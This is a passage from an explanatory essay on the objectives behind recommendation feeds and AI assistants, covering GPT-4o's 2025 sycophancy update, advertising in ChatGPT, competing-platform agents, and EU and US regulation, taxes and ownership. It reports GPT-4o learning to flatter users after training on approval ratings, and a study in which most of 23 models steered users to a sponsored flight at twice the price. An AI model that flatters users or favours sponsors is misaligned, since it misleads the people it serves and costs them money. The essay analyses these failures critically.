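The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the ratings probably increased sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats contributed too.

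Two harmless changes can combine badly. In a hypothetical example, a user plans to leave a steady job to sell an invention. The primary signal scores a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the approval signal scores the frank reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weights in training | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Primary signal 1, approval 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
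| Primary signal 1, approval 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Primary signal 0.7, approval 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Primary signal 0.7, approval 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Either change alone leaves the frank reply ahead. Both together train the model to flatter.

None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and launched, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that the new signal rewarded, so a model that had learned to win approval was bound to do well.

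OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, which reduced much of the harm, and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. Editing the weights in the objective is enough to change a feed, but it would not have helped OpenAI because those weights had already shaped the model during training.

OpenAI said it would now block a launch over problems such as deception or personality, even when user tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more attention to hands-on testing and, in some cases, run an early trial with volunteers. It did not say it would stop training on ratings, which are still useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Its first account, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". That problem is harder to fix, because the would-be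 inventor rates the reply within seconds but will need months to find out whether the advice was good.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

Since May 2025, Google has shown desktop users advertisements in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on its search pages, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, ChatGPT advertisements were available in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*).

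Advertising revenue is still small for a service of ChatGPT's size. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put it at an annual rate of $1 billion at the end of August, with more than a billion people using ChatGPT each week. That is less than $1 a year per user, while a subscriber to ChatGPT Go, the cheapest subscription at $8 a month, brings in $96 a year. OpenAI therefore loses far more when a subscriber leaves than it earns from advertising to an average user, which gives it a reason to protect users' trust. That incentive could weaken if advertising keeps growing after subscriptions stop.

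OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) says that the company optimises answers for helpfulness and that advertisements do not influence them. It also says that the company does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting* reports a similar promise, that ChatGPT should help people finish a task and then get on with their day.

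Several things separate the advertisements from the answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the advertising system works:

- It turns the conversation into search queries to find possible advertisements, and a language model nominates candidates.
- Filters check each candidate's relevance, the advertiser's budget and OpenAI's policies.
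- An auction sets the placement and price.
- Another model writes a neutral introduction, and the advertisement appears below the answer.

The advertising system runs on different models and code from the system that writes the answer. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), advertisers see only totals, such as views and clicks, and not the conversations. The test excluded users under 18 and topics such as health and politics. Users can turn off personalisation, and can avoid advertisements by paying for a higher tier or accepting fewer free messages.

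In February, OpenAI said it would show the most relevant advertiser first if several were eligible. By October, the auction made the final selection, so the order may now depend partly on bids. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, published in September, announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let people who click an advertisement talk to an agent sponsored by a business. Someone could therefore move, within one service, from an assistant whose advice OpenAI promises is independent to one that works for a seller.

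Keeping the advertising code separate from the assistant stops a bid from changing an answer directly, but it does not stop a company from gradually training the assistant to talk more about shopping. Suppose a user asks about worn-out boots. One model suggests a cobbler who can resole them for £40, and another explains what to look for in a new pair. The second answer creates more opportunities to show relevant ads. If managers judged new models partly by revenue, they would choose the second model, even though no advertiser had influenced its answer. OpenAI's stated principles rule this out. Auditors could check by asking successive versions the same questions and counting how often each one recommends buying something. Comparing free accounts with paid ones would not reveal the change if both used the same model.

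OpenAI reported in March that advertisements had not affected its measures of users' trust and that few people dismissed them. The low dismissal rate is weak evidence, because people who have learned to ignore advertisements also leave them on the screen.

### When the operator steers the answer

Without such a separation, many models will favour a sponsor. *Just Ask for a Table* describes a study by Wu and colleagues in which the operator nudged 23 leading models towards a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Most of the models recommended the sponsored flight.

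A commission could give an assistant's operator a reason to steer customers to more expensive products. At a rate of 5%, the operator earns £20 on a £400 flight and £10 on a £200 flight. The operator gains £10 by steering a customer to the more expensive flight, and the customer pays £200 more.

*Just Ask for a Table* also tested a defence, a user prompt of about thirty tokens (short pieces of text) that asks for a table. The prompt defeated the sponsored recommendations in twelve models. It probably works because a table lets a traveller compare fares and spot the cheaper one, which a single answer does not. But the user has to know to ask, and the assistant still decides which flights go in the table.

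Those tests measured what models recommend, and a person might reject the expensive flight anyway. *LLMAdBench* (2026) turns to people's reactions. It asks them to compare two versions of an answer that contains an advertisement and to say which one:

- reads more naturally
- has the more visible advertisement
- keeps the rest of the answer more useful
- would be more likely to make them click
- feels more trustworthy and less manipulative
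- they prefer overall

The instructions sensibly treat visibility as neither good nor bad, because answers to the questions can conflict. A sponsored sentence in the middle of a paragraph may read more smoothly than a labelled box because it is harder to notice. A company that trained its assistant only on overall preference could therefore teach it to hide advertisements, just as training on approval taught GPT-4o to flatter.

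People who are asked to judge how visible an advertisement is learn from the question that there is one. To find out whether people notice steering unprompted, researchers would have to let them choose a product before asking about bias. Suppose 500 people get a neutral answer and 500 get a steered one, and 30% of the first group and 45% of the second choose the sponsored product. Steering has then changed the choices of about 15 in every 100 people who got the steered answer. If 20% of each group then say the answer seemed biased, people cannot tell the difference, and a label that depends on their vigilance will not protect them.

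### Agents that compare competing platforms

An assistant could also work for the user against the platforms by asking several for an offer and picking the best. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, model when this leaves users better off than staying with the platform they already use.

In each round of the model, a user wants something, and every platform's agent offers one item from its own catalogue. The item has a true value r between 0 and 1. The platform cannot change r, but it can exaggerate:

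Claimed value = r + λ(1 − r)

A λ of 0 means honest claims, and a λ of 1 means claiming a perfect match. The user's agent sees only the claims. It learns the true value only of the item the user consumes. It usually picks the item with the highest score, with some randomness.

If the agent takes claims at face value, it is an equilibrium for every platform to claim 1, meaning that none can gain by claiming less. The agent then chooses at random. Suppose a user's original platform offers items worth 0.6, a new one offers 0.9 and three others offer 0.3. A random choice is worth 0.48 on average, so the user would have done better to stay with the original platform, even though a much better one had become available.

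Zheng and colleagues propose that the agent record how far each platform has exaggerated to this user and subtract that from the platform's future claims. After each purchase, the record moves part of the way towards the exaggeration the agent has just found. Suppose it moves a fifth of the way each time and every platform keeps claiming that its items are worth 1. After five purchases from each, a platform whose items are worth 0.3 has a score of about 0.53, and one whose items are worth 0.9 has a score of about 0.93. The agent can now tell the two platforms apart, although both still claim 1.

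The drawback is that the user has to buy bad items to find out they are bad. In one of the paper's examples, the original platform is worth c, one newcomer is worth 1 and all the others are worth nothing. If c is 0.6 and there are 32 platforms, the user gets an average value of at most 0.1 from the first 16 purchases.

The central result sets a lower limit on how much the user gains from switching to the agent:

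Gain ≥ gain if all claims were honest − (n × Ψ/T + δ/2ν)

Here n is the number of platforms and T is the number of purchases. Ψ is the loss from learning about one platform, δ is how much a platform's exaggeration varies over time, and ν is the randomness of the agent's choices. Steady exaggeration does little lasting damage because the agent can learn to subtract it, but exaggeration that varies does more. Each extra platform adds to the loss from learning.

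In a controlled simulation, the formula guaranteed a gain after 357 purchases with 4 platforms, 1,465 with 16 and 3,034 with 32. At two purchases a week, 1,465 would take 14 years. But the guarantee is very cautious. In a similar test with 16 platforms that learned how much to exaggerate, average gains appeared by 128 purchases, or a little over a year.

#### The simulated Amazon test

Zheng and colleagues also simulated broader markets, each with 128 users and 4,096 rounds. They invented the users and products in one market. For another, they grouped 2,048 musical products from Amazon's records into 32 imaginary platforms. They measured an item's value by how closely, according to a language model, its description matched the user's interests. The table shows how much users gain or lose on average, compared with staying on their original platform, when 16 platforms learn how much to exaggerate.

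| Market | Agent believes claims | Agent keeps records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented products | −0.039 | +0.048 |
| Amazon products, valued by match | −0.014 | −0.008 |
| Amazon products, valued by predicted rating | +0.006 | +0.009 |

Keeping records helped in every case. But in the main Amazon test (middle row), the remaining loss is too small to distinguish from zero, so the test does not show whether using the agent was better or worse than staying with the original platform. The best item on offer was only 0.039 better than the original platform's, and the randomness in the agent's choices reduced the benefit by 0.046, so even honest claims would have left users slightly worse off on average. Results also varied between users, with about a third losing in the invented market and about two-thirds in the main Amazon test.

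The final row shows that the answer depends on which measure of value one uses, and neither is convincing. In 119 real ratings that users gave later, products that matched their interests more closely scored slightly lower. The model that predicted ratings was no more accurate than a simpler one that ignored individual tastes.

Two of the model's assumptions also matter for real assistants. The first is that the agent learns an item's exact value as soon as the user consumes it, whereas a person may need a year to discover that a washing machine is unreliable. The second is that the agent works only for the user. Platforms can exaggerate, but they cannot pay the agent to accept their claims.

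### What an agent should maximise

Suppose an agent has to book one of three flights. A direct flight costs £220. A flight with an overnight stop costs £150, but the traveller would pay £120 to avoid the stop. A third flight costs £400 and leaves at a better time, which is worth £30 to the traveller. Counting these preferences, the flights cost the traveller £220, £270 and £370.

An agent that maximises completed tasks would have no reason to prefer any of the three flights, because they all reach the destination. This objective is still better than time spent, since it gives the agent no reason to prolong the conversation, but a commission could decide which flight the agent books. An agent that maximises money saved would book the flight with the overnight stop. Price is easy to check, but it is a poor proxy when options differ in quality, and an agent can usually save the most money by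 buying nothing.

The traveller's later judgement takes account of quality, and asking a week after the trip avoids the problem of instant approval. But people judge what they got against the alternatives they know about, so someone who enjoyed the £400 flight and never saw the £220 one may give it five stars. A survey about a feed has this weakness too, but it matters more when only the assistant has seen the alternatives.

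A duty of loyalty would require the agent to choose as the traveller would with the same information. The idea comes from fiduciary law, which obliges people such as trustees to act in the interests of those they serve. Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent (2024), in *Push and Pull*, cite a proposal by Benthall and Shekman to extend such duties to AI systems, which would have to learn people's preferences accurately and respect loyalty and care. In terms of an objective function, the agent would maximise:

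Benefit to the user + k × income to the agent's operator

Loyalty means that k is zero. Choosing the £400 flight over the direct one would lose the traveller £150 and earn the operator £35 more in commission, so the agent would choose it only if k were above about 4.3. A smaller k can change the choice when the options are close. If another direct flight costs £225 and pays £10 more in commission, the agent would choose it at any k above 0.5. The traveller would hardly notice losing £5, but over a million bookings the loss adds up to £5 million.

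Auditors could test an agent's loyalty by taking a random sample of its purchases and measuring how far each fell short of the best option available at the time. An incompetent agent's mistakes should be spread across sellers, while a disloyal agent's would favour the sellers that pay. Of the four objectives, loyalty with such an audit seems the best, with later judgements used as evidence of what users want. It still needs limits to protect other people, because a perfectly loyal agent might reserve tables at five restaurants and cancel four at the last minute.

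### Whether agents would end attention rents

Platforms can charge for prominent placement because people look at only a few results. An agent can read hundreds, so a place at the top of the page would be worth little. The lamp seller who paid £3.60 in advertising for each sale could stop paying and compete on price and quality. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe how generative models can similarly extract the useful parts of a web page and leave out the advertising, which gives people more power to "pull" in the information they want. This also threatens the sites that produce the information, many of which depend on advertising income.

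The same technology can strengthen what Wojtowicz and colleagues call "push", the power to put things in front of other people. A system that better understands a person's intentions can better target both answers and advertisements. Attention also becomes scarcer for sellers when the buyer sees one recommendation instead of a page of them. If most lamp buyers used the same assistant, a seller who gains £6 on each lamp would rather pay the assistant £5 of that than disappear from its answers. The assistant would then take more than the search page did.

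Competition between assistants would limit that fee, but only if users can leave. In Zheng and colleagues' model, an agent becomes useful by building a record of which platforms have misled its user. A new agent would have to start that record again, which could take a hundred or more purchases. An assistant that has learned a person's tastes over several years would be hard to give up even if its recommendations got worse. Letting users transfer these records to a new assistant would reduce the problem.

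Who pays the agent probably matters more than how capable it is. An agent that earns only a subscription fee gains little by steering its user to a £400 flight over a cheaper one, though it could still flatter the user to keep the subscription. An agent that takes money from sellers has the same conflict of interest as a search page, and its users are less likely to see it.

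## Laws, taxes and ownership that change a company's objective

A company has little reason to adopt a better objective if doing so costs it money. Governments can restrict how an algorithm works, give users and outsiders more power over it, or change what the company earns from it. How much these measures achieve depends on which of the four layers they affect: the model's training target, the ranking formula, the product teams' metrics or the company's financial goal.

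A measure that changes only the lower layers leaves the incentives set by the higher layers in place. If a law makes a platform halve the weight its ranking gives to replies, a team whose bonuses depend on daily use will look for another way to raise daily use, such as sending more notifications.

### The European case against TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable measures against them. The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

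In 2026 the European Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok. The first concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). TikTok called those findings "categorically false" and said it would challenge them (Daher, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*, 2026). The second set, in July, concerned the protection of minors.

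The third set, published on 6 November, concerns the ranking itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the feed shows users more of whatever kind of video interests them, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to officials, EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

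The investigators chose to study videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. Banning more content would not solve this problem, because the algorithm would keep maximising the same thing. In a 2018 note quoted by Moehring and colleagues, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that posts get more engagement the closer they come to breaking the rules, wherever the company draws the line. He wrote that this happens even when people say afterwards that they dislike the posts. Zuckerberg called the pattern natural, but Moehring and colleagues blame ranking systems that encourage creators to make such posts.

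A formula that scores each video separately also handles repetition badly. Suppose that, for a teenager who has lingered over sad videos, another sad video scores 1 and an ordinary one scores 0.6. The feed then fills up with sad videos. If TikTok applied X's discounts for repeated authors to repeated topics, the second sad video would score 0.625 and the third 0.4375, so an ordinary video would take third place. But X's discount never cuts a score below 25% of its original value. If sad videos scored 3, even the most heavily discounted one would score 0.75 and still outrank an ordinary video. A cap of two sad videos in every 20 would limit them however high they scored.

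The Commission found that TikTok's "dispersion" techniques for varying the feed are ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. It wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want, not on signals such as viewing time. That would change the ranking formula and probably the training target too. But explicit answers are scarce, so TikTok would still have to predict what most people want, and those predictions can end up favouring engagement again.

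The Commission analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. It keeps its test methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, which is sensible given how Meta learned to clean up the results of searches that Japanese officials ran. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge the evidence.

TikTok told the legal news service MLex that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted how the platform works (Dittmer, 2026, *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*). The company can now examine the evidence and respond before the Commission makes a final decision. None of the three sets of findings yet obliges TikTok to change anything, although the Commission opened its investigation in early 2024. Dittmer attributes such delays partly to the DSA's design. Regulators start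 from the platform's own risk assessment and must then prove that it falls short, without clear standards to measure it against.

If the findings stand, they will matter beyond TikTok, because the same duties apply to other very large platforms with similar feeds (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*).

### What a settlement changed for teenagers in Alabama

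The US state of Alabama obtained changes sooner. In September 2026 TikTok agreed to pay the state at least $100 million and add safety features for teenagers, avoiding an imminent trial (ABC News' *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (2026)). Teenagers there will have a two-hour daily limit, an overnight curfew and no customised "For You" page, according to Mallon's *Alabama teens getting their own version of TikTok under sweeping $100M deal* (2026).

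Only the last of these changes how the algorithm ranks videos. A time limit shortens the overrun in the two-selves model but does not affect which videos the algorithm picks during the two hours. European officials told reporters that the settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system as their own case. It also covers only one age group in one state, so TikTok's financial goal stays the same. Still, Dittmer writes that American cases against TikTok and Meta have revived campaigners' hopes after years of deadlock in Congress.

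### Two European proposals on compulsive use

In autumn 2026 the Commission proposed two laws that would turn some of these demands into general rules. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

The KIDS Act covers minors, and its Article 9 would ban social media and video platforms from using designs intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use. Examples listed by Galissaire (2026) in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* include autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks, rewards for posting, and features that take away a benefit if users don't return regularly. A platform would have to treat every user as a minor unless it had established that they were over 18.

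The Act would also prohibit platforms from recommending content to children based solely on engagement signals. Officials say the TikTok investigation inspired this provision. The word "solely" could make the rule very weak. In the earlier two-post example, the practical guide needed a weight above 1.54 on the survey prediction to rank first. A platform that chose a weight of 0.01 would no longer rely solely on engagement, but the provocative post would still lead by 1.053 to 0.288. Lawmakers could prevent this by testing the resulting feed instead of the list of signals. The proposal still needs the support of the European Parliament and member states, according to *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (Smalley, 2026).

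The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November, would protect adults too. Services would have to let users switch off features that encourage compulsive use, if the company designed them to have that effect or could reasonably have foreseen it (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Article 17 names autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI. The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). Consumer law could then apply to a design that keeps people on a free service, even if they never buy anything.

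An off switch for autoplay makes it easier to stop watching, but the value model still chooses the videos, and few people may use the switch. The Commission considered but rejected turning such features off by default for everyone, partly because this might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, finds this reasoning hard to accept. In the Commission's own consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. Facebook's experience with hidden like counts suggests that turning these features off by default would have a much larger effect than offering a switch.

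ITIF, a technology policy think tank, objects to the whole category. ITIF (2026) points out that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and argues that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction. It adds that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover books and television.

The objection is a stronger argument against the word "addictive" than against regulation. People can stay on an app longer than they want to without having a disorder, and testing what they do when the app offers them a break would measure this directly. But "excessive" needs a definition based on a test like this, or companies will not know what the law forbids.

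The wording of the EU's Digital Fairness Act is not final, and the law will not take effect soon. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Parliament and the Council, which represents member states, have yet to take positions, and that the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. The Commission could then fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

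### What the Digital Markets Act leaves alone

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to "gatekeepers", large companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. Article 6(5) bans a gatekeeper from ranking its own products and services more favourably than similar ones from other companies. It also requires transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions for ranking.

Suppose a shopping platform ranks lamps by the income it expects from each viewer. Five of every 100 viewers buy the platform's own lamp, which earns it £12 a sale, or 60p per viewer. Eight of every 100 buy an independent seller's lamp, which earns the platform a £6 fee, or 48p per viewer. The formula puts the platform's own lamp first even though fewer viewers buy it, and Article 6(5) forbids this.

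Now suppose another independent seller pays the platform £12 a sale for a lamp that five in 100 viewers would buy, so this lamp also brings in 60p per viewer. The platform could rank it first without favouring a product of its own, and shoppers would be no better served. The duty of fair conditions may require the platform to disclose how payment affects the ranking, but does not stop it from selling higher positions.

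Franck and Peitz list fifteen objectives, and the one that the ban on self-preferencing most directly restricts is selling the platform's own offers. The ban does not stop a platform from creating more advertising space, maximising engagement or promoting its owner's politics. A feed made up entirely of other people's posts may contain nothing of the platform's own to favour.

Other parts of the DMA fill some of these gaps. Franck and Peitz point to its duties on data and transparency, and to its anti-circumvention rules, which can apply when a gatekeeper uses recommendations to avoid another obligation. Article 5(9) lets advertisers ask a gatekeeper for the price of each of their advertisements, including any surcharges, and for the metrics used to calculate it. A duty like this would make it harder to maintain a hidden reserve of the kind alleged in the Amazon suits.

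A specific ban should also be faster to enforce than general competition law. The Commission began investigating Google for favouring its own shopping service in 2010 and fined it €2.42 billion in 2017, but the final appeal ended only in 2024. But the ban can have unwelcome effects. After Google changed its European search pages to comply with the DMA, it said that clicks on hotels' free direct-booking links had fallen by as much as 30% and that the traffic had moved to large booking sites. Google has an interest in making the rules look harmful, but it is plausible that when a gatekeeper gives up space, other intermediaries may take it instead of the businesses that provide the service.

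### Publishing weights, team metrics and test results

Rules about particular designs are hard to keep current because platforms change constantly. According to O'Reilly and colleagues, Google reported more than 800,000 search experiments in 2022, which led to over 4,000 changes, or about 11 a day. No regulator could review each one. O'Reilly and colleagues propose that platforms regularly disclose the operating metrics they use to allocate attention and details of how they make money from that attention.

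They argue that revenue and profit figures are not enough, because a platform can harm users of a free service by giving them worse results. Operating metrics could reveal the combined effect of many small changes. For example, quarterly figures might show that advertisements now took up six of the first ten places, up from three, while the organic rank of a typical advertised product had fallen from 12th to 30th. Consistent figures from several companies would also help regulators work out what behaviour is normal.

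Moehring and colleagues, the Knight-Georgetown group, want platforms to publish their weights, team metrics, input data, measures of long-term value to users, and audited holdout results.

For countries outside the United States, the group adds a continuous sample of the public posts people see in a typical session, samples of the posts that spread furthest and get the most engagement, and measurements of harm to at-risk groups. Researchers could then check a formula's results as well as its contents.

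Existing laws require platforms to disclose only part of how their recommendation systems work. Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain in plain language the main criteria behind their recommendations and why some matter more than others, but they need not publish numerical weights. The largest platforms must also publish risk assessments and audit reports, but not team metrics or holdout results. The European Commission can order them to explain how their systems work and are tested. A 2024 Minnesota law goes further in one respect, by requiring platforms to disclose information about their experiments on users.

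American disclosure laws also face a constitutional obstacle. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech, because they probably violated the First Amendment's protection against compelled speech. Courts might be more willing to uphold a duty to publish numbers than a duty to explain opinions, but companies would probably challenge the first kind too.

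Disclosure can also have costs. Published weights may help creators game a ranking, as the advice that followed X's release suggests.

Holdout experiments carry a more serious risk. Martin describes a Bloomberg report about a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after seeing a stream of TikTok videos about sadness and suicide. According to the report, an internal TikTok review found that he had been in a control group, about 10% of users, that did not receive a change meant to limit repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Any law that required such experiments would need the Knight-Georgetown group's exception for changes that prevent immediate harm, and someone independent to decide when it applies.

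Publishing a team metric helps investors, journalists and regulators hold a company to account, though it does not oblige the company to change the metric. If a company says it values well-being but pays its teams bonuses based on daily use, outsiders can see the conflict.

### Refusing a personalised feed

Article 38 of the DSA requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. This limits the data a feed uses, but the company can still choose the feed's objective. TikTok's version, for instance, shows videos that are popular locally and around the world, so it relies largely on other people's engagement instead of the user's own.

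Australia's proposal is more specific about what people would get instead. eNCA reports that platforms would have to let users opt out of the algorithm in favour of a feed focused on friends, family and the pages they follow. This would suit Facebook better than a service built around strangers' videos. Moehring and colleagues point out that a platform without a "follow" function could not build a feed from followed accounts.

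Few people seem likely to switch off personalised recommendations, even when they have the option. In a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries, only one in five said they would do so if they could. Lisa Harrison, a communication lecturer at Flinders University, told AFP that whether anyone actually does "is another matter". Most users of Twitter and Bluesky have kept the default feed.

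Even if one in five people switched, the effect on a company would be modest. If they cut their time by 20%, as people with a chronological feed did in Facebook's 2020 experiment, total use would fall by 4%, and the platform would still earn most of its revenue by maximising engagement for everyone else.

Moehring and colleagues propose a more useful choice of feeds, at least one of which must support users' long-term value. That feed would be the default for minors, and a platform that knew too little about what minors value in the long term would have to give them a non-personalised feed.

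#### American laws and the First Amendment

Legislators in 35 American states introduced more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 2023 and 2024, according to Moehring and colleagues. More than a dozen became law, and companies or their trade groups challenged many of those in court. In 2024, California and New York passed laws that restrict "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. These laws target feeds that select posts using data about the user, so minors can still see a feed of the accounts they follow.

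The central legal question is whether ranking is speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court wrote that a platform engages in protected expression when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards. It left open whether this is also true of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of California's restrictions stand at an early stage of the case but blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default.

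Under this distinction, a feed that only maximises predicted engagement might receive less protection than one that promotes civility or accuracy, because the second expresses a judgement about content. States may therefore find it easier to let people refuse an engagement-based feed than to require feeds to give social values a particular weight.

### Taxing profit, revenue or harm

Taxes and charges can reach the top layer, the company's financial goal, but only if they change which choice earns the most. Let x be the hours a month that an average user spends on a platform, which the company can influence through its design. Suppose advertising brings in £(20x − x²) million a year, and each hour costs the company £4 million in computing and payments to creators. The company's annual profit in millions of pounds is:

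Profit = 20x − x² − 4x

Profit is highest when x is 8. Suppose also that use causes £x² million of net harm to users and others. The table shows what the company would choose under different measures, with amounts in millions of pounds.

| Measure | Hours chosen | Government receives | Company keeps | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8 | 0 | 64 | 64 |
| 25% tax on profit | 8 | 16 | 48 | 64 |
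| 20% tax on advertising revenue | 7.5 | 18.75 | 45 | 56.25 |
| Charge of £1 for each £1 of harm | 4 | 16 | 32 | 16 |

A proportional tax on profit doesn't change which algorithm a company prefers. If the tax is 25%, the company keeps 75% of whatever it earns, so the algorithm that earns the most before tax also earns the most after it. Such a tax can still raise money for public purposes.

A tax on advertising revenue reduces the hours the company chooses, because the company cannot deduct its costs. At a tax rate of t, it chooses 10 − 2/(1 − t) hours. But if extra hours cost nothing to provide, the company would choose 10 hours with or without the tax, for the same reason that a profit tax changes nothing. Since showing someone one more post costs little, a revenue tax does little to reduce engagement.

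Changing the source of a company's income may do more. If a company can earn £30 a year from a user through advertising or £28 through a subscription, a tax of more than about 7% on advertising revenue makes the subscription more profitable. In 2019 the economist Paul Romer proposed a tax on targeted advertising, partly to encourage this shift.

Companies can also pass a revenue tax on to their customers. In 2020, Britain introduced a 2% tax on the revenue of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces. Amazon then raised many of its fees to British sellers by 2%, and Google added a 2% charge to advertisements shown in Britain, so sellers and advertisers bore much of the cost.

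#### Making the company pay for harm

The charge on harm works best in the table because it makes harm part of the company's own calculation. Executives would then have a financial reason to change the team metrics and weights themselves, without a regulator specifying either. But the charge depends on measuring harm accurately. If auditors could detect only half the harm, the company would choose about 5.3 hours, and harm would be £28 million instead of £16 million. The company would also profit from making harm harder to detect.

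Fraud is a more practical harm to start with than sadness or hostility because banks record what victims lose. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on payment rules that require a platform to compensate banks that have reimbursed fraud victims, if the platform knew about the fraudulent content and didn't remove it. This gives platforms a reason to act on reports of scams, but it may also discourage them from looking for scams themselves, because their liability depends on what they know.

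Fines can also charge for harm, but they have to exceed the profit from causing it. In the example, moving from 8 hours to 4 costs the company £16 million a year. Suppose these figures describe its European business, which provides a quarter of its worldwide revenue of £384 million. A fine of 6% of worldwide revenue would be about £23 million. That is between one and two years' lost profit, so a company that cared only about money would pay it and continue unless it expected further penalties. The DSA addresses this by letting the Commission add daily penalties until a company complies.

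### Charging users instead of advertisers

With a subscription, revenue no longer depends directly on how much time people spend. If users pay a fixed monthly fee, each extra hour in the example costs the company £4 million and brings in nothing, unless it makes people more likely to renew. If hours beyond five a month have no effect on renewals, the company has no reason to aim for more than five.

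Subscriptions still reward companies for forming habits, since someone who opens an app every day is unlikely to cancel it. They also give companies a new incentive to keep charging people who no longer want the service. Stanciuc reports that the Digital Fairness Act would ban free trials that quietly become paid plans and require online cancellation in a few clicks. Such rules would be largely unnecessary if subscriptions automatically made companies serve their customers.

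Subscriptions do not solve the product market trap either. A student might pay for TikTok for the same reason they use it now, which is that everyone else is there. Fees also exclude people who cannot afford them, so companies often keep a free version with advertising. Netflix added a cheaper plan with advertisements in 2022, and OpenAI sells subscriptions alongside the advertisements in ChatGPT. If a company with both sources of income uses one ranking system for everyone, its advertising business can still shape what subscribers see.

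### Public-benefit and non-profit ownership

Ownership determines whom the company's leaders answer to. In Delaware, where many large American companies register, a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. In the terms of the example, it would maximise:

Profit − k × harm

The best choice is then 8/(1 + k) hours. If k is 1, the company chooses 4 hours, the same as under the full charge on harm. If k is 0.1, it chooses about 7.3 hours. The law does not set k, and users cannot sue if the directors choose a low value, because only shareholders with holdings above a certain size can sue over the balance.

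Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, shows how investors can affect such a commitment. It became a certified B Corporation in 2012 by meeting a non-profit's social and environmental standards. It sold shares to the public in 2015. To keep the certification, it would have had to become a benefit corporation. In 2017, under pressure from investors over costs and growth, its board replaced the chief executive and cut jobs. That November, Etsy announced it would give up the certification.

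Etsy later raised its fee on each sale, from 3.5% to 5% in 2018 and to 6.5% in 2022. In 2019 it began giving priority in American search results to items with free delivery, which pressed sellers to absorb the delivery cost or raise their prices. Total sales on the site roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2022, partly because of the pandemic, so many sellers may have gained despite the higher fees. Nobody can know what Etsy would have done if it had kept its certification. But the commitment was voluntary, so the company could drop it when it became inconvenient.

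A legal form is harder to abandon than a certificate, but it still allows very different objectives. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit foundation. A little over three months later, it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Public-benefit status is therefore compatible with the business model that created the conflict of interest in search. The tests do not show that OpenAI neglected its mission, since advertising can pay for free access.

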